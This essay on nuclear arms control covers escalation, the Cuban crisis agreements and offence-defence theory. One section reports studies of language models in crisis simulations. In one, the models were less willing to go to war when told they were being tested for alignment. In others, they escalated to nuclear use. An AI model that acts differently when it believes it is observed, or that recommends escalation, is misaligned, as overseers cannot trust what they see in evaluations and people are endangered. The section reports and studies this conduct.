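The Shenzhen summit in November did little to bring them together. The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), lists the promised dialogue on nuclear risks last of its four points, after points on fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. Reuters reported that Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the forum for nuclear issues the three countries have had with Britain and France since 2010 has produced no tangible results on arms control.

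The lack of a new treaty fits the view that agreements follow good relations, since Russia is still at war in Ukraine and the United States and China are rivals. But Reuters reports that American allies worry Trump and Putin have grown closer, and this closeness has not produced even a temporary limit.

The stalemate also roughly fits Vaynman's theory. Putin has dominated Russian politics since 2000 and Xi has led China since 2012, so Washington has had little reason to revise its view of either. Moscow and Beijing have seen more political change in Washington, but they already knew Trump from his first term. If the theory is right, a new leader in Moscow or Beijing would make an agreement more likely even before anyone knew what that leader wanted.

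The two views lead to different advice. *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* argues that the United States may have to expand some of its forces before China will negotiate. Vaynman told the Council on Foreign Relations that she saw no reason why Russia and China would not respond by expanding theirs. She considers new agreements with both "very possible". Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, concludes from Vaynman's book that governments should look for openings in times of rapid change and mistrust.

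Neither view fully explains why governments that say they want talks have not begun them. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) suggests that each government fears looking too eager, because its rival may then demand concessions on other issues. Some Russian officials, for example, may want to save arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. Weisiger also thinks that today's leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as dangerous enough. During the Cold War, he writes, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make leaders see the danger.

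## How does fear of escalation lead rivals to agree?

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a nuclear war, but both feared that one might start anyway. Rivals who share that fear have a reason to cooperate even if they distrust each other and agree on little else. What they will agree to depends on how they think an unwanted war could begin, and on whether one of them finds the danger useful.

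### How fear can start a war

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Nuclear rivals face the same problem if whoever strikes first can destroy many of the other's weapons before they leave the ground.

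Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses nothing in peace, 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 60 if it strikes first, because the rival hits back with whatever survives. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to attack, the state's expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, while striking loses it 60 whatever the rival intended. The state does better to strike once *p* exceeds 60%, even though it would much prefer peace.

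If the rival protects its forces, more of them survive to retaliate, and the state might lose 90 by striking first. The state then does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 90%. Because the rival knows this, it has less reason to fear a strike and so less reason to launch one.

Jervis pointed out that the usual calculation leaves out how a state expects to fare if peace lasts. A government that thinks its position is crumbling may not regard peace as free. If peace costs it 30, waiting has an expected cost of 30(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, and the thresholds fall:

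| | Striking first costs 60 | Striking first costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace costs nothing | 60% | 90% |
| Peace costs 30 | 43% | 86% |

Protecting the rival's forces helps in both rows, and helps more when the state is pessimistic. But a state that expected to lose more than 60 from peace would attack a vulnerable rival even if it did not fear being attacked. Its motive would be political, and reassurance about the rival's intentions would not remove it.

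This arithmetic supports the analysts who wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles. Schelling compares the two sides to wary business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

### Does fear feed on itself?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small fear on one side could alarm the other, whose alarm would increase the first side's fear, and so on until someone attacked. He modelled two rational players who understood their predicament, gave each a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and found that their fears did not build up gradually.

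In the example with the 60% threshold, suppose each side knows that the other has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason. This is below the threshold, so neither chooses to strike. Each can work out that the other will make the same choice, so the risk stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 65%, its rival strikes to prevent the attack, and the first side, foreseeing this, tries to strike too. So the fear either doesn't change the two sides' decisions or makes war certain.

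Schelling found two ways fear could still compound. First, people may shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. Second, even calm governments depend on warning systems that can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may also act on weaker evidence.

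Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus some fraction of its rival's chance. If the fraction is one half, both chances settle at 4%. If it is nine-tenths, they settle at 20%. If it is 0.97, they reach 67%, which is above the 60% threshold, so both sides would choose to strike. A measure that makes each side slightly less jumpy could therefore greatly reduce the danger when tension is high but would hardly reduce it when tension is low.

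Some strategists doubted that fear of moving second was a likely cause of war. Herman Kahn, whom Jervis quotes, ranked it low among the possible causes because he thought leaders would draw back from any step that made war inevitable, as long as they were consciously in control. The First World War is the obvious example of a war that began this way, but Jervis calls that history ambiguous and says scholars dispute it fiercely.

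### Deliberate strikes, accidents and misread signals

An unwanted war could begin in several ways, and different measures guard against each:

| How the war starts | Example | Measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| One side strikes because it expects an attack | Each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground | Submarines and hardened silos; limits on weapons suited to a first strike |
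| An accident or unauthorised act | A warhead explodes by mistake, or an officer fires without orders | Locks and command procedures; a duty to tell the rival at once |
| One side misreads a signal | A crew takes a mock attack for a real one | Hotlines; advance notice of launches; rules for ships that meet |

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that "accidents do not cause war", because someone has to decide to respond, and will decide in haste only if waiting seems dangerous. He therefore separated the risk of an accident from the risk that an accident leads to war. For example, keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but a government with bombers safely airborne can take longer to investigate a suspicious radar signal.

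For the same reason, he doubted that fewer weapons would always mean less danger. A small budget may leave a force vulnerable, with poor communications and weak safeguards against mistakes. Better warning is only a partial substitute for protected weapons, because a government with fifteen minutes' notice must still risk either starting a war over a false alarm or losing its forces to a real attack.

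Schelling wanted rivals to prepare ways of reassuring each other. After an accident, one government could tell the other what had happened and ask it not to act until the situation was clear. If both had put their forces on alert, they would need a way to stand down together, since whoever stood down first would be exposed. Observers could confirm that neither side was preparing to attack, though they might also help a rival find targets.

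Newer weapons have created more signals to misread. Klare (2020) notes in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* that some radars and command centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack them with missiles or through computer networks just to win a conventional battle, but its rival might take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike and launch its own nuclear weapons before it lost them. Klare proposes that nuclear powers promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, which would restrict how they use their weapons without reducing how many they own.

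### What followed the Cuban Missile Crisis

The crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island. According to Jervis, a local Soviet officer had acted against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced Kennedy that he could not let the crisis go on. Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked for Kennedy, wrote that the president's fear was "not of Khrushchev's intention, but human error".

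Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance of a settlement because that was faster than the diplomatic channels. Over the next decade, the two governments made three agreements to reduce the risk of an unwanted war:

- **The hotline (1963)** was a direct teletype link between the two capitals.
- **The nuclear accidents agreement (1971)** required each side to tell the other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might cause a nuclear explosion. It also required notice of missile launches that would go beyond a country's own territory towards the other.
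- **The incidents at sea agreement (1972)** told ships to keep clear of each other's formations and banned mock attacks in which crews aimed guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. It also provided for regular meetings between the two navies.

The best evidence for the hotline comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for American intervention in the war. But leaders cannot use a hotline to reassure a rival they really are threatening. In October 1973 Moscow warned that it might send troops to the Middle East, and Washington put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

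It is harder to show that the accidents agreement worked. In 1979 American computers reported a Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. In both cases officers judged the warning false without consulting the other side. These episodes support Schelling's claim that time to check the evidence matters, but they do not show that the promise to share information prevented a war.

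The agreement on incidents at sea has a stronger record. American and Soviet ships had collided twice in two days in the Sea of Japan in 1967. Serious incidents became less common after 1972, and the two fleets avoided a clash when they crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the change, but the agreement stayed in force when relations worsened again. It did not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to sail, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

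In 1960 Schelling suggested that coming close to war might lead to "crash" disarmament if it destroyed both sides' confidence in deterrence. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers instead set up the hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear of escalation explains the hotline well, since it came within a year of the crisis, but it is less able to explain the 1972 limits on strategic weapons, which came a decade later and, as the ABM Treaty showed, also served other purposes.

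### Why a state may want some risk

Measures that make crises safer may also tempt governments to start them. Schelling described brinkmanship as standing on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where neither rival knows exactly when he will slip. A government that steps onto the slope puts pressure on its rival because both could fall, so it does not have to convince the rival that it would deliberately jump.

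A state can use the risk of nuclear escalation to protect an ally. An American threat to destroy the Soviet Union over an attack on West Berlin might not have been credible, since the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States in return. But the United States could credibly threaten to send troops into a fight that might escalate. Schelling thought that even a limited war that the United States was unlikely to win could deter the Soviet Union, because it carried a small risk of becoming a nuclear war.

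If neither side would ever start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel free to fight a smaller one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this problem the stability–instability paradox. Jervis quotes Colin Gray's conclusion that the United States could not accept so much stability that it ruled out using strategic nuclear weapons first.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing a border town and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the chance of escalation is 2%, the expected loss is 20 and the state holds back. If a hotline and better safeguards cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 and the attack becomes worthwhile. But some crises would break out anyway, and the safeguards would make each one less likely to escalate. They would therefore lower the overall danger of nuclear war unless they made crises at least four times as common.

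Schelling and Halperin accepted that such agreements might make local wars more likely, but thought this could be acceptable if they also made a general war less likely. Jervis thought the problem would arise only if arms control succeeded far better than it was likely to. In his view, large military organisations are too complicated for anyone to remove the danger of losing control, so enough risk would remain to make leaders cautious. If leaders did come to see crises as safe, they would take bolder steps to restore the danger.

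The historical evidence is mixed. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil soon after testing nuclear weapons, which fits the paradox. Yet India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, and fear of escalation is one plausible reason. By Jervis's count, the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a major crisis by 1991. If the hotline and the agreements of the early 1970s had made confrontation feel safe, there would probably have been more crises.

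A state with weak conventional forces has the most to lose from removing the risk of escalation. Pakistan, for example, threatens early use of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack by India. Such a state may accept a hotline, which leaves its threat in place, but refuse to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

### AI models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to try out language models for analysis and advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence the options that reach a leader. If rivals relied on models that readily recommended escalation, both would have a new reason to fear an unwanted war.

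The models' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models gave lower ratings with the added sentence.

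The added sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' ratings. That factor was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian deaths for 12 models with it. A government that tells a model its values are being tested may therefore see more restraint than the model would show in use. However, the scenario was a war to change another country's policy, so the ratings do not show how the models would respond to fear of an attack.

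Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.

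In the scenarios about arms control, two of the models, GLM and Gemini, declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, but the questions allowed only a yes or a no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The high refusal rates may therefore partly reflect the lack of a conditional option, since real governments rarely offer unconditional restraint.

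Simulations with many turns have produced much more nuclear use. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident could push a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

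At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

The rules partly explain these results, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne's games also gave the two sides many chances to escalate, averaging about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain much, but not all, of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues.

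The models did not always escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one, in which it was much more willing to escalate. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

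Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested whether communication helps in a game closer to Schelling's problem. Two copies of a language model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65% of games, but in 42.5% when the players could send each other messages. It broke out in 81.3% of games with three players, and in every two-player game in which the players knew which round would be the last.

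The result for messages is weaker evidence for hotlines than it appears, because nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either player could read a message. The prospect of talking, or the change in the instructions, must have made most of the difference. The game also differed from Schelling's example of the burglar and householder, who would both have preferred peace. It ranked attacking alone above mutual peace, so some players may have attacked in the hope of winning.

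Earlier work found the same tendency in older models. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported that all five models in a wargame by Rivera and colleagues escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

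Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about human leaders. They suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express more doubt in private, but what they say there is unlikely to become training data.

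Few studies compare models with people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested, so a defence ministry would need to test the system it planned to use.

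## Do weapons that favour offence make agreement easier or harder?

Rivals have more reason to limit a weapon that makes attack easier, because each would be safer if neither had it. But agreeing to the limit is also riskier, because a state that keeps to it while its rival cheats may lose a war before it can catch up. Whether such a weapon makes agreement easier or harder depends on which effect is larger.

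In 1978, Jervis distinguished two meanings of an advantage for the offence. The first is that a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is that, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first than to wait. The relative cost mainly affects arms races, and the reward for striking first mainly affects crises.

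Suppose a rival in an arms race spends an extra 100 on its forces. If each side can offset the other's last increase at half its cost, the state spends 50, the rival answers with 25, and so on. Their combined extra spending never exceeds 200. If offsetting an increase costs one and a half times as much as the increase, the successive amounts are 100, 150, 225, 338 and 506, and they keep growing until one side runs out of money.

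### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combined the question of who has the advantage with a second one: can states tell forces built to attack from forces built to defend? The answers give four possible worlds, each of which he illustrated with a historical or nuclear example:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it; nuclear rivals with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A milder security dilemma: most of history; nuclear rivals with well-protected land missiles |
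| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed: nuclear rivals whose missile submarines are easy to find | Doubly stable: Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons; nuclear rivals whose submarines are hard to find |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged the balance between offence and defence. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but after Bismarck's quick victories the leaders expected short wars, and each army thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. The navies, by contrast, recognised that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ships in port, so they prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war. Jervis admits that his theory cannot easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

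Jervis's nuclear examples depend on how many missiles an attacker must fire to destroy one of its rival's. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos and has none left. If each missile carries four, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 500 missiles and keep the other 500. Jervis therefore warned that land-based missiles with multiple warheads could recreate the most dangerous of the four worlds.

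Missiles on submarines are different because a state does not hunt submarines with them. It needs sonar, aircraft and other anti-submarine forces, so a state that does without those forces shows that it is not planning a first strike. But a state with no such plan may still need anti-submarine forces to protect merchant shipping, and it may study how to find submarines to learn whether its own are safe.

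Rivals that accept the status quo could ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones if the two can be told apart. In 1933 President Roosevelt told the disarmament conference in Geneva that if all states gave up the weapons that make attacks succeed, defences would "automatically" become impregnable. Jervis could name only two such treaties, the Washington naval agreements and the ABM Treaty. He concluded that either states do not always want their rivals to be safe or offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart.

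Even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons, because defence is too expensive, it needs to retake lost ground, or it has an ally it can help only by attacking. After the First World War, for example, France could protect its allies in eastern Europe only by invading Germany. An aggressor may also want defences, to hold one frontier while it attacks across another. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid.

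### How much trust does a limit need?

The four worlds describe when cooperation is likely but not how confident a state must be before it restrains itself. A stag hunt with numbers gives an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gets 4 if both sides restrain themselves, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 0 if it restrains itself alone. If *q* is the chance that its rival will show restraint, the two choices are worth:

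restrain: 4*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 4*q*

arm: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Restraint is at least as good if 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means that *q* must be at least 2/3.

Suppose that a new weapon makes a surprise attack decisive, so that the state gets −6 if it restrains itself while its rival arms. Restraint is then worth 10*q* − 6, and *q* must be at least 8/9 for restraint to be worth at least as much as arming. If the weapon also makes a mutual arms race ruinous, at −4, arming is worth 7*q* − 4 and the threshold falls back to 2/3.

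| | Restrain alone | Both arm | Gain from mutual restraint over a race | Lowest *q* for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Being exploited is disastrous | −6 | 2 | 2 | 8/9 |
| A race is ruinous too | −6 | −4 | 8 | 2/3 |

The trust a limit requires depends on how much worse it is to be exploited than to race. That gap is 2 in the top and bottom rows and 8 in the middle one. A limit is worth four times as much in the bottom row as in the top row, yet it requires no more trust. A frightening weapon is therefore not in itself an obstacle to agreement. The hardest weapon to limit is one that would let a cheat win quickly but that two rivals could tolerate if both had it.

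Offensive weapons may also raise the payoff from arming alone. If it rises from 3 to 3.5, the trust threshold goes from 67% to 80% when the gap is 2, and from 89% to 94% when the gap is 8. Once arming alone pays more than 4, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to justify restraint in a single round.

Besides inspecting each other, governments can narrow the gap by putting obstacles in an attacker's way. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which slowed both armies invading Russia and Russian armies invading its neighbours.

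Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, saw a natural role for arms control in situations like the stag hunt. With some technologies, a state does best to match its rival, deploying its forces for attack if the rival deploys for attack and for defence if the rival deploys for defence. Such technologies favour neither offence nor defence, and an agreement can help both states settle on deploying for defence.

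### Which weapons are offensive? Geneva, 1932

The most ambitious attempt to act on this idea was the League of Nations disarmament conference. On 22 April 1932 the delegates approved the principle of "qualitative disarmament", or prohibiting whole classes of weapon. They asked committees of experts to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians (League of Nations, *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons*, 1932).

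The experts on land weapons soon reached a deadlock over tanks. Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, reported in a telegram of 31 May (*500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*) that Britain wanted to count all armed and armoured vehicles above 25 tons as offensive. France would agree to count only tanks of about 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could be used against permanent fortifications. This puzzled Gibson, because the French had earlier seemed to regard very heavy tanks as defensive on account of their short range.

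According to Gibson, politics shaped the experts' technical opinions. The states defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties had taken from them. France disliked any limit on mechanised warfare, Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles, and Poland feared losing its defences against the Soviet Union. A week later, the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported that the land committee could not agree unanimously that any single weapon was offensive.

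The naval delegates had similar arguments. Time magazine reported that a French delegate called Germany's new "pocket battleship" definitely offensive. His German counterpart asked about the big ships that had blockaded German ports during the war. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the exercise hopeless, because a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

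The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive even if the line between the two is blurred. He had a point, since Jervis notes that most states at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker. In July, Britain was proposing to abolish tanks above 20 tons and mobile guns above 155 mm, and broadly agreed with an American plan on guns, according to Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament.

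The committees also agreed more easily when they used a different test. The chemical weapons committee agreed unanimously that gas threatened civilians but split over whether it was offensive. It also wanted to ban incendiary projectiles except those designed to shoot down aircraft, so it judged similar weapons by their purpose.

A better definition of a tank would probably not have saved the conference. EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference* recounts that France wanted guarantees against Germany before it would accept any limit, while Britain wanted France to disarm and the United States to help defend Europe. The United States hesitated to commit to permanent verification. Germany walked out in October 1933. For France, showing restraint while Germany armed was far worse than continuing a race that France was then winning, which is the middle row of the stag-hunt table.

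The Washington naval agreements of 1922 avoided the question that the Geneva experts later failed to answer. A battleship can attack or defend, so the negotiators relied on distance instead. Because Japan had a smaller fleet and the United States had agreed not to fortify its western Pacific bases, each fleet would have been strong near home and weak after crossing the ocean. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The United States refused to extend the limits on fortification to Hawaii, whose defences did not threaten Japan.

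### Limiting defences: the ABM Treaty

Missile interceptors that protect cities can help an attacker more than a defender, even though they look defensive because they stay on home territory until an attack comes. Suppose a country has 80 interceptors that never miss, and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival fires them all first, 920 get through. If the country strikes first and destroys 900 of them, only 20 of the remaining 100 get through. A rival that saw these defences being built might want to strike before they were finished.

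Jervis classed defences for cities as offensive where peace rests on the threat of retaliation, because they weaken that threat. For the same reason, some arms controllers opposed city defences but favoured interceptors around missile silos, which protect a country's ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side one site around its capital and one around a field of silos.

The Pentagon's leaders, Laird and Packard, had accepted a low limit only because of Congress, and they changed their minds when it seemed Congress might pay for more sites around missile silos. In 1971 the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It later proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside the silos, while the Soviet Union would keep only its site at Moscow. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviet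 Union would accept only equality.

The two governments had to agree on what counted as a missile defence, because an air-defence missile can also be tested against warheads. Their definitions covered the power and size of search radars and how each side could test air-defence missiles. A total ban on missile defences would have been easier to check, but Pentagon officials accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep testing.

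It also helped that cheating would have been slow, because a national missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was finished. A state that kept to the treaty would have had time to respond, so being cheated would have been only slightly worse for it than an arms race.

The treaty is weaker evidence that limiting one dangerous weapon makes rivals safe. The 1972 agreements did not restrict multiple warheads, and both superpowers went on to deploy thousands of them. Trachtenberg blames the Soviet build-up on Soviet aims, but multiple warheads may have given both sides another reason to keep building. One missile could now attack several silos, which made land missiles more useful for a first strike and more valuable as targets.

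### Tanks again: Europe in 1990

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe returned to the weapons that had divided the Geneva experts. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris in November 1990. Their negotiators had set out to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep no more than:

- 20,000 battle tanks
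- 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

The treaty defined a battle tank partly by its gun and a minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes. The signatories did not have to decide whether a tank was offensive, because they capped tanks instead of banning them and gave both alliances the same ceiling. Equal numbers make a large offensive harder if an attacker needs to outnumber the defender. Since an army can still mass its tanks in one place, the treaty also set lower limits for some regions, including central Europe, and provided for inspections.

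These choices suggest that states failed to define a tank in 1932 largely for political reasons. By 1990 Moscow was willing to accept parity, but before the signing the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

The treaty led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, but it does not show that limits on offensive forces prevent war between hostile alliances, because the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and formally withdrew in 2023. The limits lasted while Moscow had little wish to attack but failed to restrain it later, much as Gray would have expected.

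### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jervis's theory is useful only if someone can tell whether offence or defence has the advantage. The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had used the concept of an offence-defence balance too loosely for it to explain anything. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) lists several rival definitions, including how easily a state can conquer territory, which kinds of weapon it has, and how much an attacker must spend compared with a defender.

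Stephen Van Evera, one of the theory's main defenders, also includes diplomacy in the offence-defence balance, such as whether other states will band together against an aggressor. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports the objection that this makes the theory nearly circular, because if the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, it is hardly surprising that war is more likely when conquest is easy.

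A narrower definition based on technology avoids this circular reasoning but has other problems. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber examined railways, modern artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons, and disputed the usual view that some of these innovations favour offence and others defence. The tank shows why scholars disagree. Many of them think it gave the attacker an advantage in the 1930s but, as Fearon points out, they also think the defender had the advantage when NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks faced each other across Germany in the 1970s and 1980s.

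One explanation is that armies had learned to use tanks better. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) applied the offence-defence balance to military operations and argued that the best defences are usually deep, giving ground at first and keeping troops in reserve to counterattack. According to a review, *Military Power* (2005), his later book treats how armies use their forces as at least as important as their numbers and technology. If Biddle is right, inspectors who count tanks will miss much of what makes an army dangerous.

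Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied that critics exaggerate the difficulty of measuring the balance. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent 100 and an attacker would need to spend 300, the ratio is 3. If a new weapon cuts the attacker's cost to 150, the ratio falls to 1.5. Defence is still cheaper, but the balance has moved towards offence. This answers critics who say the concept explains little because defence always has the advantage.

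Glaser and Kaufmann want analysts to assume that both sides use their weapons as well as possible. On that assumption, Germany's victory over France in 1940 may reflect German skill more than any advantage tanks give an attacker. Fearon agrees that when one army masters a new weapon before others do, the balance of power changes, though the offence-defence balance may not. But he thinks anyone predicting what governments will do must look at their actual plans.

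The cost ratio makes the concept clear but is still hard to apply. To estimate the attacker's costs, an analyst has to forecast a war that has not happened, and governments have often made such forecasts badly. Bressler and colleagues name several invasions that leaders expected to be quick but that became years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

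### Does an advantage for offence lead to war?

Fearon tried to judge whether offence or defence had the advantage by looking at how wars were fought, without classifying weapons. He reasoned that defence has the advantage if evenly matched states fight long wars of attrition, and offence does if they fight short wars with decisive battles. By this measure, defence was stronger in Europe between 1648 and 1789, and offence was stronger between 1815 and 1914. Yet wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier period, the opposite of what offence-defence theory predicts.

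Fearon explains this by arguing that offensive advantage makes war riskier for rulers. A king who fought over border fortresses in 1750 might lose a province, but after Napoleon a ruler who lost a war might also lose his throne. Fearon adds that the great powers may have tacitly kept their armies small because each knew that its rivals would match any build-up. If so, weapons and methods that favoured attack encouraged restraint.

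Fearon's measure is flawed because it covers only the wars that leaders chose to fight. If nineteenth-century rulers went to war only when they expected to win quickly, their wars would look short and decisive whatever the balance between offence and defence. He also found two facts that support the usual view. Neighbours fight each other far more often than distant states do, and the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Distance favours the defender, and so do nuclear weapons, at least if they can survive a first strike.

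Bressler and colleagues question whether a greater offensive advantage is always worse. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are long. When offence is very strong, war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

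Part of the reason is that extra weapons matter most when attacker and defender have similar chances. Suppose that an attacker with forces *a* facing a defender with forces *d* wins with probability *ma* / (*ma* + *d*), where a higher *m* means a greater advantage for offence. If the two forces are equal, 10% more weapons change the attacker's chance as follows:

| *m* | Chance with equal forces | Chance with 10% more |
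|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 52.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 90.8% |

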